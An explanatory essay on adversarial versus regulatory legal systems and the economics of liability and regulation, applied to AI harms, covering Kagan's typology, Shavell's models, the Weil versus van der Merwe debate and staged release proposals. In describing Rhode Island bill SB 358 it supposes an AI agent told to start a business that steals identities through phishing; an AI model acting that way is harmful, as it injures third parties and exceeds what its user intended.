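# Adversarial and Regulatory Legal Systems in the Governance of AI Safety and Accountability

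## What are adversarial and regulatory legal systems?

Governments control activities that can hurt people mainly through adversarial or regulatory legal systems. An adversarial system relies mainly on disputing parties and their lawyers to bring claims, gather evidence and shape the law by arguing over what it means. A regulatory system relies mainly on officials to set rules, supervise firms and decide cases within a hierarchy. The United States is the usual example of an adversarial system and the European Union of a regulatory one, although Americans also regulate a great deal and Europeans also sue. Both now have to decide who is accountable for harm caused by artificial intelligence.

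The standard account of the difference comes from Robert A. Kagan, a political scientist and law professor at Berkeley. In *Adversarial legalism and American government*, Kagan (1991) argued that the United States is the only rich democracy that habitually makes and carries out policy through legal disputes, with officials aware that courts may review their decisions. He called this "adversarial legalism".

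### One injury under each system

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website. The chain is the deployer, the organisation that puts the AI system to use, and the company that trained the underlying model is the developer. A customer who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether she can also take ibuprofen for a sore back, and the chatbot answers yes. Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of bleeding, and four days later she is in hospital with a bleeding ulcer.

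In an adversarial system, it is up to her to start the case. Her lawyer files a claim against the chain and the developer without needing any official's approval, demands the chat logs, the test results and the emails in which staff discussed drug questions, and questions the engineers under oath. Each side hires its own experts. A judge decides questions of law and which evidence is admissible, and a jury decides whether the companies are liable and for how much. More probably, she accepts a settlement before the case reaches a jury. The companies or their insurers pay it, and her lawyer keeps a share.

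In a regulatory system, officials have already written a rule by the time she types her question. It might require anyone offering automated medical advice to test it against known drug interactions, keep records and report serious injuries. The chain or the hospital reports the bleed, and an inspector opens a case. The agency's own staff collect the logs and test records, and its officials decide whether anyone broke the rule. They can order the chain to fix or withdraw the chatbot. They can also fine the chain, but the money goes to the treasury rather than to her. Public health insurance and sickness benefit cover her treatment and lost wages, whether or not anybody was at fault.

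The adversarial system does nothing if the harmed patient decides not to sue, and the regulatory system may have no rule to enforce if no official foresaw chatbots giving drug advice. In practice, countries borrow from both systems. American agencies also investigate, and European patients can also go to court.

### Kagan's four boxes

Kagan defines adversarial legalism, in The Regulatory Review's interview *Regulation in a Litigious State*, as making policy, carrying it out or resolving disputes through "party-and-lawyer dominated" legal contestation. *American Adversarialism* (Kritzer, 2004), a review of Kagan's book on the subject, explains the two parts of this definition. "Formal legal contestation" means that people with competing interests readily invoke legal rights and duties, backed by courts and penalties. "Litigant activism" means that the parties' lawyers, rather than judges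 or officials, assert the claims, look for the legal arguments and submit the evidence. *Do Lawyers Cause Adversarial Legalism?* (Kagan, 1993) had listed a further ingredient, uncertainty, which makes a good advocate worth paying for because official decisions are variable and reversible.

Kagan contrasts adversarial legalism with its alternatives on a grid with two axes, which *The Organization of Administrative Justice Systems* (Kagan, 2006) applies to government agencies. The first axis runs from informal decisions, where officials have wide discretion, to formal ones, where detailed written rules bind both the procedure and the result. The second runs from hierarchical authority, where a fairly insulated official controls the case, to participatory authority, where the people subject to the decision can argue with the decision-maker and change the outcome.

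| | Informal | Formal |
|---|---|---|
| **Hierarchical** | *Expert or political judgment.* A panel of government-appointed doctors decides whether an injured worker qualifies for a benefit. | *Bureaucratic legalism.* A tax office applies the tax code to a return. |
| **Participatory** | *Negotiation or mediation.* A consumer-protection official brokers a settlement between a shopper and a merchant. | *Adversarial legalism.* Lawyers fight out a civil case in an American court. |

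The pharmacy chatbot case could be handled in any of the four ways. A board of pharmacologists might withdraw the chatbot because they thought it unsafe, without citing a rule. Lawyers would have little influence on the board, since its authority would rest on its expertise. An official might instead help the patient and the pharmacy chain agree on a payment. The regulatory system in the example above belongs at the top right, under bureaucratic legalism. This is Kagan's version of the sociologist Max Weber's ideal bureaucracy, in which officials find the facts, apply central rules uniformly and answer to their superiors.

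Kagan adapted the grid from two older schemes. Mirjan Damaška, a Yale scholar who had trained and taught in Yugoslavia, compared legal procedures by how a state organises its officials and by the purpose it assigns to justice. Von Mehren's *The Importance of Structures and Ideologies for the Administration of Justice* explains that Damaška's "hierarchical" officials are permanent professionals in a strict chain of command who apply technical standards. His "coordinate" officials are often laypeople who share authority roughly as equals and decide by the community's general sense of justice. On the second axis, a "reactive" state uses courts only to settle disputes, while an "activist" state uses them to carry out its policies. Kagan's hierarchical–participatory axis is close to Damaška's first, but he replaced the second, the purposes of the state, with the formality of rules.

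Kagan also drew on Jerry Mashaw, an administrative lawyer whose *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983) distinguished three ways for an agency to decide individual cases. The agency can apply detailed rules uniformly, trust its professionals' judgment, or give people the right to contest its decisions. Kagan widened Mashaw's category of expert judgment to include political judgment.

All four boxes are ideal types, and a single programme can fit more than one. In the American disability-benefit programme, Kagan notes, front-line staff apply detailed rules to written files, but rejected applicants can appeal and appear in person, often with a lawyer. A programme can also change type over time. California designed its workers' compensation scheme to pay injured employees without costly legal conflict, but claimants' lawyers gradually made it intensely adversarial.

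### Three contrasts that come apart

In an adversarial legal system the parties move a case along, while in a regulatory system officials do. People often conflate this distinction with two others, one about timing and one about how trials are run. Ex post liability is an obligation to pay for harm after it has occurred, while ex ante regulation imposes duties such as testing, reporting or licensing beforehand. In an adversarial trial, the lawyers present the evidence to a judge or jury who mostly listen, while in an inquisitorial trial the judge leads the inquiry.

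The terms "party-driven", "ex post" and "adversarial" are easy to confuse because an American injury suit is all three. But when an American agency takes a polluter to court, an official starts the case and the duty existed before any harm, yet the trial is as adversarial as any other. Private parties can also enforce ex ante rules. The Sherman Act of 1890 made monopolies and agreements in restraint of trade criminal offences and let private citizens and companies sue over them, as the legal historian Lawrence Friedman recalls in *The Same Only Different* (2020).

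People can receive payment after an injury without suing. Kagan observes that European countries look after accident victims mainly through health care and social benefits, which officials administer. In a German lawsuit, the parties file the claim and name their witnesses, but the judge asks most of the questions.

How a country runs its trials is a poor guide to how it governs its industries, as Britain shows most clearly. America inherited the adversarial trial from Britain, yet British pollution inspectors in the 1980s worked by persuasion and hardly ever prosecuted. Kagan (1988), in *What Makes Uncle Sammy Sue?*, drew this from a study by the political scientist David Vogel, who found no clear evidence that either country's environmental policy worked better than the other's. Even for trials, the usual pairing of common law with adversarial procedure and continental law with inquisitorial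 procedure is crude. Koh (2008), in *Mirjan Damaška*, explains that Damaška rejected it and replaced it with his two axes.

### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Ex post liability comes mainly from tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation even if they had no contract with whoever hurt them. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, as when a driver reads a text message, runs a red light and hits a cyclist. Strict liability applies regardless of the care taken, so a demolition firm that uses explosives must pay for a neighbour's cracked wall even if it took every known precaution.

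Product liability law holds manufacturers and sellers responsible for harm caused by defective products. If the lid lock on a new pressure cooker fails and the cook is scalded, she can sue the manufacturer even though she bought the cooker from a shop. American courts generally apply strict liability when a product left the factory with a flaw. When the claim concerns the design or the warnings, they usually ask whether the manufacturer could reasonably have done better, which is close to a negligence test.

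The choice of legal theory changes what the pharmacy's customer has to prove. Under negligence, she would argue that a careful company would have tested the chatbot on common drug interactions. Under product liability, she would argue that the chatbot was a product and that it was defective.

### What makes American litigation run

A person of ordinary means can sue a large American company because a lawyer has a financial reason to take her case. Under a contingency fee, the lawyer charges nothing upfront and takes a share of whatever the client wins, often about a third. At that rate, the lawyer earns $100,000 from a $300,000 settlement and nothing if the client loses. Each side also normally pays its own lawyers, so if the pharmacy's customer loses, she does not owe the chain's legal bill, whereas in Germany she generally would.

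Class actions deal with harms too small to sue over one at a time. If a company overcharges a million customers by $20 each, none of them will hire a lawyer to recover $20, but one of them can sue for $20 million on behalf of all if a judge agrees that their complaints are similar enough. Courts can also award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish outrageous conduct and deter others, so a company whose internal emails would look bad in court has a strong reason to settle.

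Those emails come out through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and testimony. Jury trials depend on this stage because twelve citizens cannot easily reassemble every few weeks as new facts turn up. The trial has to take place in one stretch, so the lawyers have to investigate first. A continental court can hold another hearing when something unexpected comes up. Von Mehren points out that heavy investigation before trial strengthens the people who prepared the case and encourages the judge to stay passive. He wonders whether the jury, perhaps a historical accident, explains American civil procedure better than Damaška's theory of how officials share authority.

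Juries also make outcomes harder to predict, which in Kagan's account makes a skilful lawyer more valuable. Very few disputes reach a jury, because cost and delay push most people to settle, even when that means giving up part of a valid claim.

### How regulators work

Coglianese and Kagan (2007), in *Regulation and Regulatory Processes*, describe regulation as rules, backed by consequences, that specialised agencies enforce to prevent misconduct by businesses and other organisations. A legislature usually passes a statute in general terms and leaves an agency to fill in the detail by rulemaking. American agencies must publish a draft, take public comments and justify the final rule. One theory is that Congress likes this procedure because interest groups who follow the drafts will raise the alarm if an agency departs from what Congress intended. Evidence for this theory is mixed. For example,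 when Congress tried to raise Medicare fees for primary care doctors, the agency in charge responded more to comments from specialists.

Licensing goes further than rulemaking because a firm must satisfy officials before it may start operating. Inspectors then check whether firms follow the rules, and agencies fine those that don't. Through judicial review, a firm or advocacy group can ask a court to strike down a rule or penalty on the ground that the agency exceeded its powers or failed to justify its decision.

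The same tools can produce very different regimes. American clean air and water laws of the 1970s set fixed deadlines and penalties of up to $25,000 per day of excess emissions. Britain's air pollution inspectors settled on "presumptive limits" after private talks with the technical staff of selected companies. The British inspectors fall on the informal side of Kagan's grid, so a regulatory system can rely on expert judgment and negotiation as well as bureaucratic legalism.

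American regulation can also turn into litigation. According to Kagan's 1988 essay, federal mine-safety officials imposed 140,000 fines in 1980, and the hearings that followed kept 13 government lawyers fully occupied. Coglianese and Kagan report that regulators who expect a court challenge spend longer building a case for each rule, and that some agencies have allegedly retreated from making rules at all.

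### Why the United States relies on lawsuits

Kagan begins his explanation with distrust of bureaucracy. In the Regulatory Review interview, he says that Americans on both the left and the right challenge agency rules in court, and that Congress authorises private lawsuits because it suspects officials will not enforce the law adequately.

His 2006 paper explains the mechanism. Congress may face a president from the other party, who appoints the heads of the agencies. Its members fear that an appointee, now or in ten years, will quietly abandon the programme they have just enacted. If they give citizens and advocacy groups a right to sue, people whom no president can dismiss can defend the programme in court. Western European parliaments have less to fear, because new governments there do not routinely replace all senior civil servants with partisans.

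Public demand was another cause. During the twentieth century, people in all rich countries came to expect protection from injury, pollution and discrimination. Western Europeans got much of it from ministries and welfare states, while Americans, who disliked high taxes and big government, got more of it from the courts. Kagan treats the legal profession as a secondary cause that sustains the pattern but did not create it.

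Kritzer finds this explanation unsatisfying. Canada and Germany are federations too, and in a 2002 survey only 30% of the French trusted their government, yet none of these countries developed the American pattern. He suspects that faith in law itself sets Americans apart. Kagan can reply that the causes work in combination, but a combination found in only one country is very hard to test. Kritzer also doubts that adversarial legalism grew as sharply after 1960 as Kagan believes. Kagan had written that trials were far shorter then, but the median federal trial lasted one day in 1960 and two days in 2000.

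### What litigation costs and what it is good for

When an interviewer asked what role litigation should play in regulation, Kagan answered "As little as possible", and called it "costly, very slow, and often infuriating". His best-known case, a dispute over dredging Oakland's harbour, involved nine years of lawsuits and delay. He still thinks litigation is essential against a firm that persistently breaks the rules, and against an agency whose rule has no basis in evidence and would do more harm than good. Kagan said one of its virtues is its power to "pry open the files of corporate product designers", which officials may lack the staff or will to do.

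The political scientists Thomas Burke and Jeb Barnes, writing for the Niskanen Center, trace the drawbacks and benefits of adversarial legalism to the same features. Anyone may bring a claim, so disputes can drag on as long as somebody can pay to continue. Courts can respond to a new problem without waiting for a legislature, but this also means companies cannot tell in advance what the law will require of them. In *Kagan the Explorer*, an earlier essay in The Regulatory Review, Burke and Barnes write that most people with a grievance never sue, so adversarial legalism often gives them too little law despite its reputation for excess.

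### How uniform are national styles?

Kagan warned that generalising about a whole country's legal system is risky, and the American evidence supports this. Experts used to repeat that interest groups challenged 80% of the rules issued by the Environmental Protection Agency, the federal pollution regulator. Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, recounts in The Regulatory Review's *Robert A. Kagan* that he checked the court records and found that closer to 80% of the rules had never been litigated. Observers notice disputes more readily than compliance, so they may well have exaggerated how adversarial the country is.

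Some American institutions hardly fit the label. The National Transportation Safety Board determines the causes of air crashes, and the Federal Reserve sets interest rates, largely on their own authority. On paper, even the big regulators of workplaces, pollution and medicines look like bureaucratic legalism, as Burke and Barnes point out. The typology therefore works better for describing a particular programme than for sorting whole countries, and a country's AI law could fit several categories at once.

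The differences may also be shrinking. Friedman accepts Kagan's picture of the United States but expects common economic and cultural pressures to push rich countries' legal systems in the same direction. Scholars of the European Union disagree about how far that has gone. In *Kagan's Atlantic Crossing* (Bignami and Kelemen, 2017), Kelemen sees the spread of "Eurolegalism", a milder European version of adversarial legalism, while Bignami, who studied data privacy, sees more enforcement by agencies and more cooperation with firms.

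## When do lawsuits control risk better than rules?

Kagan described how countries control dangerous activities. Economists have asked which method prevents more harm for its cost. They usually compare liability imposed after harm occurs (ex post) with regulation imposed beforehand (ex ante), rather than adversarial with regulatory systems.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the Harvard economist Steven Shavell identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

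### Shavell's four determinants

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to whoever creates the risk, which makes sense if that person understands it best. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives the example of a man chopping down a tree in his backyard. An official knows almost nothing about the chance that this tree will hit the neighbour's garage. Regulators do better when the danger is obvious, as with speeding past a school, or when judging it takes medical or ecological expertise that ordinary firms lack.

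The threat of damages also works only on people and companies that can pay them. A hotel fire or a dam collapse can cost more than the owner has, and an owner who couldn't pay the full damages, known as "judgment-proof", has too little reason to prevent it. Regulators can require a hotel to install sprinklers regardless of its owner's wealth.

Some injurers escape liability because nobody sues. A patient with lung cancer may never learn whether the cause was his workplace, medical X-rays or neither. Other harms are spread across so many people that no victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile.

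Lawsuits can cost less to run than regulation because courts act only after someone is hurt, while regulators have to check careful and careless firms alike. But lawsuits are expensive once they start. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on legal and other costs for every dollar a victim receives. Insurance compensates people much more cheaply, so Shavell thinks the case for liability has to rest largely on the accidents it prevents.

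Shavell found that practice roughly fits this analysis. Countries leave everyday accidents mainly to tort law and regulate the big hazards to health and the environment. He called the fit very approximate, because interest groups also influence what governments regulate.

### A $2 million precaution

Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million harm from 5% to 1%. It prevents $4 million of harm on average, so it is worth taking. Whether anyone takes it depends on who decides and how much they expect to save.

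| Who decides | Expected saving | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A firm that will pay for all the harm it causes | $4 million | Takes the precaution |
| A firm whose victims will sue successfully after one harm in three | $1.33 million | Skips it |
| A firm with $40 million in assets | $1.6 million | Skips it |
| A regulator who thinks the chance of harm falls by only one percentage point | $1 million | Does not require it |

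A firm with $40 million in assets can lose no more than that, so it treats a $100 million harm as a $40 million one. A firm that is certain to be sued successfully will find the precaution worthwhile only if it has more than $50 million in assets.

Small gaps in liability can add up. A firm with $70 million in assets would take the precaution if it were certain to lose in court after an accident, because the precaution would save it $2.8 million. A firm with unlimited assets would take it if victims sued successfully two times in three, because it would save $2.67 million. But if a firm has $70 million in assets and victims sue successfully two times in three, the precaution would save it only $1.87 million, so the firm skips it.

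Courts can raise damages to make up for harms that don't lead to a successful lawsuit. If victims successfully sue after one harm in three, tripling the award to $300 million restores the firm's expected saving to $4 million. This works only if the firm can pay $300 million, so it would not change the decision of the firm with $40 million.

In Shavell's 1983 model, a firm's socially optimal spending on care, *x*, minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident and *h* is the harm it would do. A firm that faces only liability instead minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*q* min(*h*, *y*), where *q* is the chance of a lawsuit and *y* is the firm's assets. The two formulas match only if a lawsuit is certain and the firm can pay in full. The regulator cannot see each firm's *h*, so it sets one standard suited to the average firm. That standard is too strict for the safest firms and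 too lax for the most dangerous.

He worked through a case in which accidents cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the firm. The best single standard requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care. Liability alone does better than that standard when firms have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, but worse when they have $60,000 and a 50% chance.

Combining regulation with liability works best for the richer firms. The regulator can lower the required spending to $70 because the threat of lawsuits makes most firms spend more than that. Only firms whose accidents would cost less than about $13,000 spend just the required amount. For the poorer firms, the required spending stays at $86.12 and liability adds nothing.

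### When nobody knows what a court will demand

Shavell's reason for combining lawsuits with rules is that firms sometimes avoid paying. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found another reason, which applies even to a rich firm that is certain to be sued. Under negligence, a firm pays nothing if it takes enough care but pays for all the resulting harm if it falls just short. A firm that knows how much care the courts will require spends just enough to meet that standard, but one that has to guess may spend too little or too much.

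Suppose the firm in the example thinks a court would find it negligent 40% of the time if it skipped the $2 million precaution and 20% of the time if it took it. Skipping the precaution would cost the firm $2 million in expected damages (40% of $5 million). Taking it would cost $2.2 million, which is the price of the precaution plus $200,000 in expected damages. The firm therefore skips the precaution, even though its benefit to society is twice its cost.

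Liability can also lead the firm to spend too much on precaution. Suppose the firm has taken the precaution but still sees an 80% chance that a court would find it negligent. Another measure, costing $500,000, would reduce the chance of harm only from 1% to 0.9% but would impress a jury, cutting the chance of a negligence finding to 10%. The firm's expected damages fall from $800,000 to $90,000, so it spends $500,000 to prevent $100,000 of expected harm.

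In the working paper behind the article, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) contrasted car accidents, where precedent is well established, with genetic engineering, where the first courts to hear a case would struggle to say how much care was enough. Their equations imply that firms take too little care when the legal standard is very unpredictable, because a little more care barely improves their chances in court. Regulators can correct this by setting a minimum level of care. They should set it lower than they would if nobody could sue, since liability still gives firms some reason to be careful.

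Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the article, found a gap in the proof. The damages a firm expects in the cases it loses may differ from the average over all cases. The result still holds under mild extra assumptions, for example that courts award the average harm from such an accident and that the chance of an accident is unrelated to the standard the court adopts.

AI is closer to genetic engineering in the 1980s than to car accidents, because courts have decided few cases about general-purpose models. A developer can therefore only guess what testing a court will consider reasonable.

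### Pressure on courts and regulators

These models assume honest courts and regulators. Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer dropped that assumption in *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (2003), which tries to explain why Americans turned to regulation in the decades around 1900. By then, railways and large industrial companies were rich enough to bribe judges or wear down the people suing them.

Glaeser and Shleifer argued that firms have a strong incentive to corrupt courts because a penalty that comes only after harm has to be large. A firm facing a $100 million judgment would gain from spending almost that much to escape it. If a regulator reliably checks for the $2 million precaution, a fine slightly above $2 million is enough to make firms comply, so a firm has far less to gain from corrupting the inspector.

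Regulators are vulnerable to capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it supervises. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a central agency is easier to lobby than courts spread across many states. They add that companies can lobby legislatures to weaken tort law, as American industry groups have long done.

*Modeling the Choice Between Regulation and Liability in Terms of Social Welfare* compares regulation that firms can capture with liability that extends to a firm's lenders or insurers. Either can be the better choice, depending partly on the cost of better protection and how much it reduces the chance of an accident. We therefore can't choose between them based on the risk of corruption without knowing which institution is weaker in a particular country.

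### How the determinants apply to AI

Developers know more about their own models than officials do, because they hold the training data, test results and records of use. This favours liability over rules, as does the variety of AI systems. Coglianese (2023), in *AI Safety and Accountability*, listed differences in algorithms, data and uses as a key factor in choosing what the law should require. In Shavell's model, a uniform standard performs worse the more firms differ in the harm they could do. A rule written for a pharmacy chatbot, for example, would suit a coding agent badly.

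However, a developer can know its model well and still misjudge the danger. It may know how accurately the model answers questions about viruses, while a security agency knows more about who would misuse the answers. Shavell extended his analysis to cover this case. If firms underestimate the risk because they lack information that regulators have, regulation can be better than liability, even when liability would otherwise work well.

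The largest developers could pay damages for most accidents, but a start-up that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model might go bankrupt after one serious injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that even a rich developer has no financial reason to take extra care against a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth.

The chance of escaping a lawsuit depends on the kind of harm. The pharmacy customer has a chat log and a hospital record, so she knows whom to sue. If a thief uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never find out that AI was involved. A victim who does find out has to decide whether to blame the developer, a company that modified the model, or the thief. When AI-generated lies distort an election, hardly anyone has an injury that a court would recognise.

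Regulation costs less to run when there are few firms to supervise. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, while a great many businesses deploy them. Lawsuits avoid the cost of inspecting all those businesses, but a trial about why a model misbehaved requires expensive experts.

People also sue for their own reasons, so there may be too few lawsuits or too many. In an example from Shavell's 2008 article, a firm could eliminate a certain harm by spending one hundredth of what the harm costs. If suing costs more than the victim lost, nobody sues and the firm does nothing, unless enough victims can join in a class action. Victims may also sue over accidents that care could not have prevented, which costs money without making anyone safer.

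Liability therefore looks strongest for traceable injuries caused by firms that can pay, and regulation for harms that are diffuse or enormous. AI scholars disagree mainly about whether legislators could reform tort law to cover enormous harms too.

### Should tort law be central?

Van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law an "important, albeit subsidiary" role in governing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). They would probably choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one. But when they wrote in 2024, the United States had hardly any regulation of frontier AI, while tort law already covered every developer.

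Some proposals for governing AI would keep tort law even after Congress passed strong regulation. Courts can judge each case on its facts, even if no one predicted the problem. Breaking a safety rule is powerful evidence of negligence, so lawsuits give firms another reason to comply. Obeying the rules usually does not guarantee immunity, so firms also have a reason to do more than the rules require.

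The legal scholar Gabriel Weil's reply, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), starts from the fact that developers profit from powerful AI while other people bear much of the risk. The textbook remedy is to make whoever creates a risk pay for it. Governments can do this for climate change by taxing each ton of carbon, because emissions are easy to measure even though nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Weil thinks the reverse is true of AI, because nobody can measure how much risk a particular training decision adds, but victims will often be able to trace the harm to a particular system.

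Weil also doubts that officials know enough to write good rules. If a rule is clearly worth its cost, he argues, a developer that expects to pay for harm will probably take the precaution anyway. In less obvious cases, officials have to estimate both the danger and the cost of compliance, so some rules will be too strict and others too lax. Rules are also poor at getting companies to develop new safety methods.

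The best answer to this is the "winner's curse" that van der Merwe and colleagues describe. Developers respond to liability according to their own estimates of the risk, so the companies that underestimate it most will be the most eager to release their models. In the earlier example, a fully liable firm that wrongly believes the precaution cuts the risk by only one percentage point will skip it, just as the mistaken regulator fails to require it. Weil would address this by requiring insurance, so that a more cautious company, the insurer, has to price the risk.

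Van der Merwe and colleagues also disagree with Weil about strict liability. They worry that it could discourage useful innovation, because society gains more from AI than developers can charge for. Weil would use subsidies to reward developers for those wider benefits and still make them pay for harm. He adds that strict liability is easier for courts to apply, because they don't have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a highly technical field.

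In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Weil gives another reason to prefer strict liability. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether he was drunk or speeding, not whether he should have bought a smaller car. Weil expects courts to be just as narrow with AI, checking whether a developer followed established safety practices but not whether it should have built such a system at all.

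Shavell's analysis supports Weil here. A firm that can avoid liability by taking due care ignores the harm that remains, so it does too much of the risky activity. Shavell gives research and development as an example of behaviour that courts would find hard to include in a standard of care.

A model by Schwartzstein and Shleifer also supports the worry about innovation. In the model, both courts and regulators make mistakes about whether a firm should have taken a precaution. They found that letting regulation displace lawsuits can be efficient when an activity's benefits to society exceed the harm expected from too little care.

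Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a tort claim can take years or decades to reach a final judgment, and that most viable claims settle without creating a precedent. Weil agrees that judges may move too slowly, so he wants legislatures to set the liability rules in advance.

He helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that would do this in some cases. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and it steals people's identities through phishing emails. If neither the user nor anyone who modified the model intended or could have foreseen the theft, the bill would make the developer liable without proof that the developer was careless.

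Weil's reliance on legislation weakens his position in one respect. Part of tort law's appeal is that it applies without a new statute, and a legislature willing to impose strict liability might be willing to pass safety rules too. He can reply that legislators can make developers pay for the harm AI does without agreeing on how dangerous it is.

Each side concedes a good deal. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that regulation may fall behind the technology, but they think current tort law cannot deter the largest disasters. Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages after near misses.

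In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil accepts that lawsuits cannot produce enough safety research, because everyone benefits from a discovery whether or not they paid for it. They also cannot do much about governments, which damages rarely influence, or about developers who move abroad. His other 2024 essay describes how Meta could publish a model that Chinese companies learn from, leading OpenAI to respond to the competition by releasing something unsafe. No court would plausibly hold Meta liable for the result, so Weil is open to some direct regulation of open-source models.

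Van der Merwe and colleagues make the better argument about current tort law. Weil argues mainly for tort law that legislatures could create, and that argument depends on developers or their insurers judging the risks sensibly.

### Disagreement about risk and the two-stage release

Weil claims in a 2025 essay that liability works well even when people disagree deeply about how dangerous AI is, because courts can wait to see who gets hurt. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In their economic model, making developers pay for harm fails because people disagree.

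The model has one developer and two periods. The developer's AI may harm everyone, including nonusers, and the harm grows with the number of users. In the first period, the developer can sell to everybody or run a beta test on a limited group, which may reveal how harmful the product is. In the second, it sells to everybody or withdraws the product. Without regulation, the developer releases the product too widely because it ignores most of the harm to others.

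Suppose the government taxes the developer for all the harm that actually occurs, which has the same effect as strict liability. The developer then makes exactly the choices society would want if the two agree about the risk, but not if the developer is more optimistic. For example, suppose a release would bring in $5 million, and society expects it to cause $10 million of harm but the developer expects only $1 million. The developer expects to pay $1 million in tax, so it goes ahead.

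The government could instead charge for expected harm in advance, using its own estimate. A $10 million tax would stop that release. Getting the developer to run a beta test of the right size is harder. An optimistic developer expects good news from the test, so it wants to include more people than would be best for society. The right tax has to offset each developer's optimism, which the government cannot observe. If officials ask, developers will pretend to be pessimistic, because pessimists pay less. A uniform rate would lead some developers to test on too many people and others on too few.

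Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage policy that does not require the regulator to know what developers believe. If uncertainty is low, the regulator allows full release at once. If it is high, the regulator permits a beta test and caps the number of users. The cap depends only on the regulator's own estimates, and every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator, so they all test on exactly that number of users. The regulator then reviews the results and either approves full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product.

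The policy also works when developers cannot pay for all the harm they cause. In that case, a tax on actual harm fails even if everyone agrees about the risk.

Limited trials have precedents. Britain's financial regulator introduced a "regulatory sandbox" in 2015, in which firms test new products on a small number of customers. More than 50 regulators have since adopted the idea. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks before wider deployment. Guerreiro and colleagues cite this as evidence that developers will sometimes run such tests voluntarily. But in their model, a developer left to itself tests on more people than it should.

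Regulation does better in this model partly because of the model's assumptions. Guerreiro and colleagues use the regulator's beliefs to measure what is good for society, so a regulator who exaggerates the danger would block useful products, and this would count as a success in the model. They mention regulatory capture as a serious risk but leave it out of the equations. They also accept that liability performs well when developers know much more than regulators, the two largely agree about the risk, and courts can enforce damages.

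Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, preferred liability to a tax because liability does not require the state to estimate expected harm in advance. He would use a tax only to make up for harms that never lead to a lawsuit. Liability does spare the state that estimate, but the developer still has to make one before a release. Insurers could provide a second estimate, as Weil suggests, although Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies.

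The two-stage policy also works only if the developer can withdraw the product. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy. Such a release cannot be reversed, so there is no second stage, and the regulator has to allow or forbid the release using only what it knows at the start.

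## How did each system handle earlier hazards?

The most direct way to compare legal systems is to study companies that operate under several of them. In 1995, researchers at Berkeley began interviewing more than 100 executives and lawyers at multinational corporations, along with over 40 consultants, officials and other outsiders. Kagan and Axelrad collected the project's ten case studies in *Regulatory Encounters*. Each follows a company doing similar work in the United States and at least one other rich democracy, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of the law.

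### The same company in different countries

The written standards were mostly similar, but officials applied them differently, and American opponents of a project had more ways to challenge it. The starkest example is a waste company's plans to build or expand landfills in four places.

| | California | Pennsylvania | England | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company's legal costs** | $15 million | $1.45 million | About $137,000 | Under $50,000 |
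| **Time to get permission** | 11 years | About 5 years | 8 years | About 5 years |
| **Concessions to the community** | $10 million | About $3 million | Just under $2 million | Inexpensive changes to the site |

In California, the company needed permits or agreements from 16 agencies, and local opponents sued it more than once with help from a rival waste firm. In Pennsylvania, a single state agency issued the main permit and coordinated the others, and nobody sued. Legal costs in California were about ten times those in Pennsylvania, which were about ten times those in England. The number of agencies involved may therefore matter as much as the country.

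Delays in the United States sometimes postponed protection. A chemical manufacturer told regulators in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States that solvents had leaked from its underground tanks. Settling how to investigate and clean up the site took little more than a year in Britain and just over five in the Netherlands. At two American sites it took 11 and 15 years, and the company estimated that the extra studies and negotiations there cost $8 million to $10 million. Its cleanups in Britain and the Netherlands were well under way while it was still waiting for approval at the American sites.

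The book found much smaller differences in how well each system protected the public. In five of the ten cases, the American system cost more without any clear gain in protection. One electronics company controlled waste water more consistently at its Japanese plant than at its American one, even though the American limits were stricter and regulators had fined only the American plant.

Three other cases were harder to judge. Ford waited more than four years for permits to change its car-painting operations at two American plants, compared with five months at one German plant and 17 months at another. It installed similar pollution controls in both countries, though the American controls were somewhat tighter. In Minnesota, neighbours who challenged the permit won a place on a task force that helped design a solution to the smell from the plant. That solution may have worked better than Ford's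 in Cologne.

Injury lawsuits showed a similar gap in cost. A risk manager at a large chemical company said that for every 100 product liability claims the company faced in the United States, there were 20 to 25 in Western Europe and none in Japan. The United States accounted for 55% of the company's sales and 85% of its spending on such claims.

American regulation was sometimes faster or less demanding than regulation in Europe or Japan. European regulators examined the manufacture of a genetically engineered medicine more closely than the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did. New chemicals usually reached the market faster in the United States than in Europe or Japan, because American officials required toxicity tests for only about a quarter of them. In each field, a single federal agency held most of the authority, and companies rarely took it to court.

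These findings rest heavily on what company staff told the researchers. Staff had reason to complain about costs and to describe their foreign plants as safe, and Kagan calls the conclusion about protection tentative. American law may also have improved the foreign plants. One consultant estimated that about 75% of big American companies required their subsidiaries abroad to match the companies' environmental performance at home.

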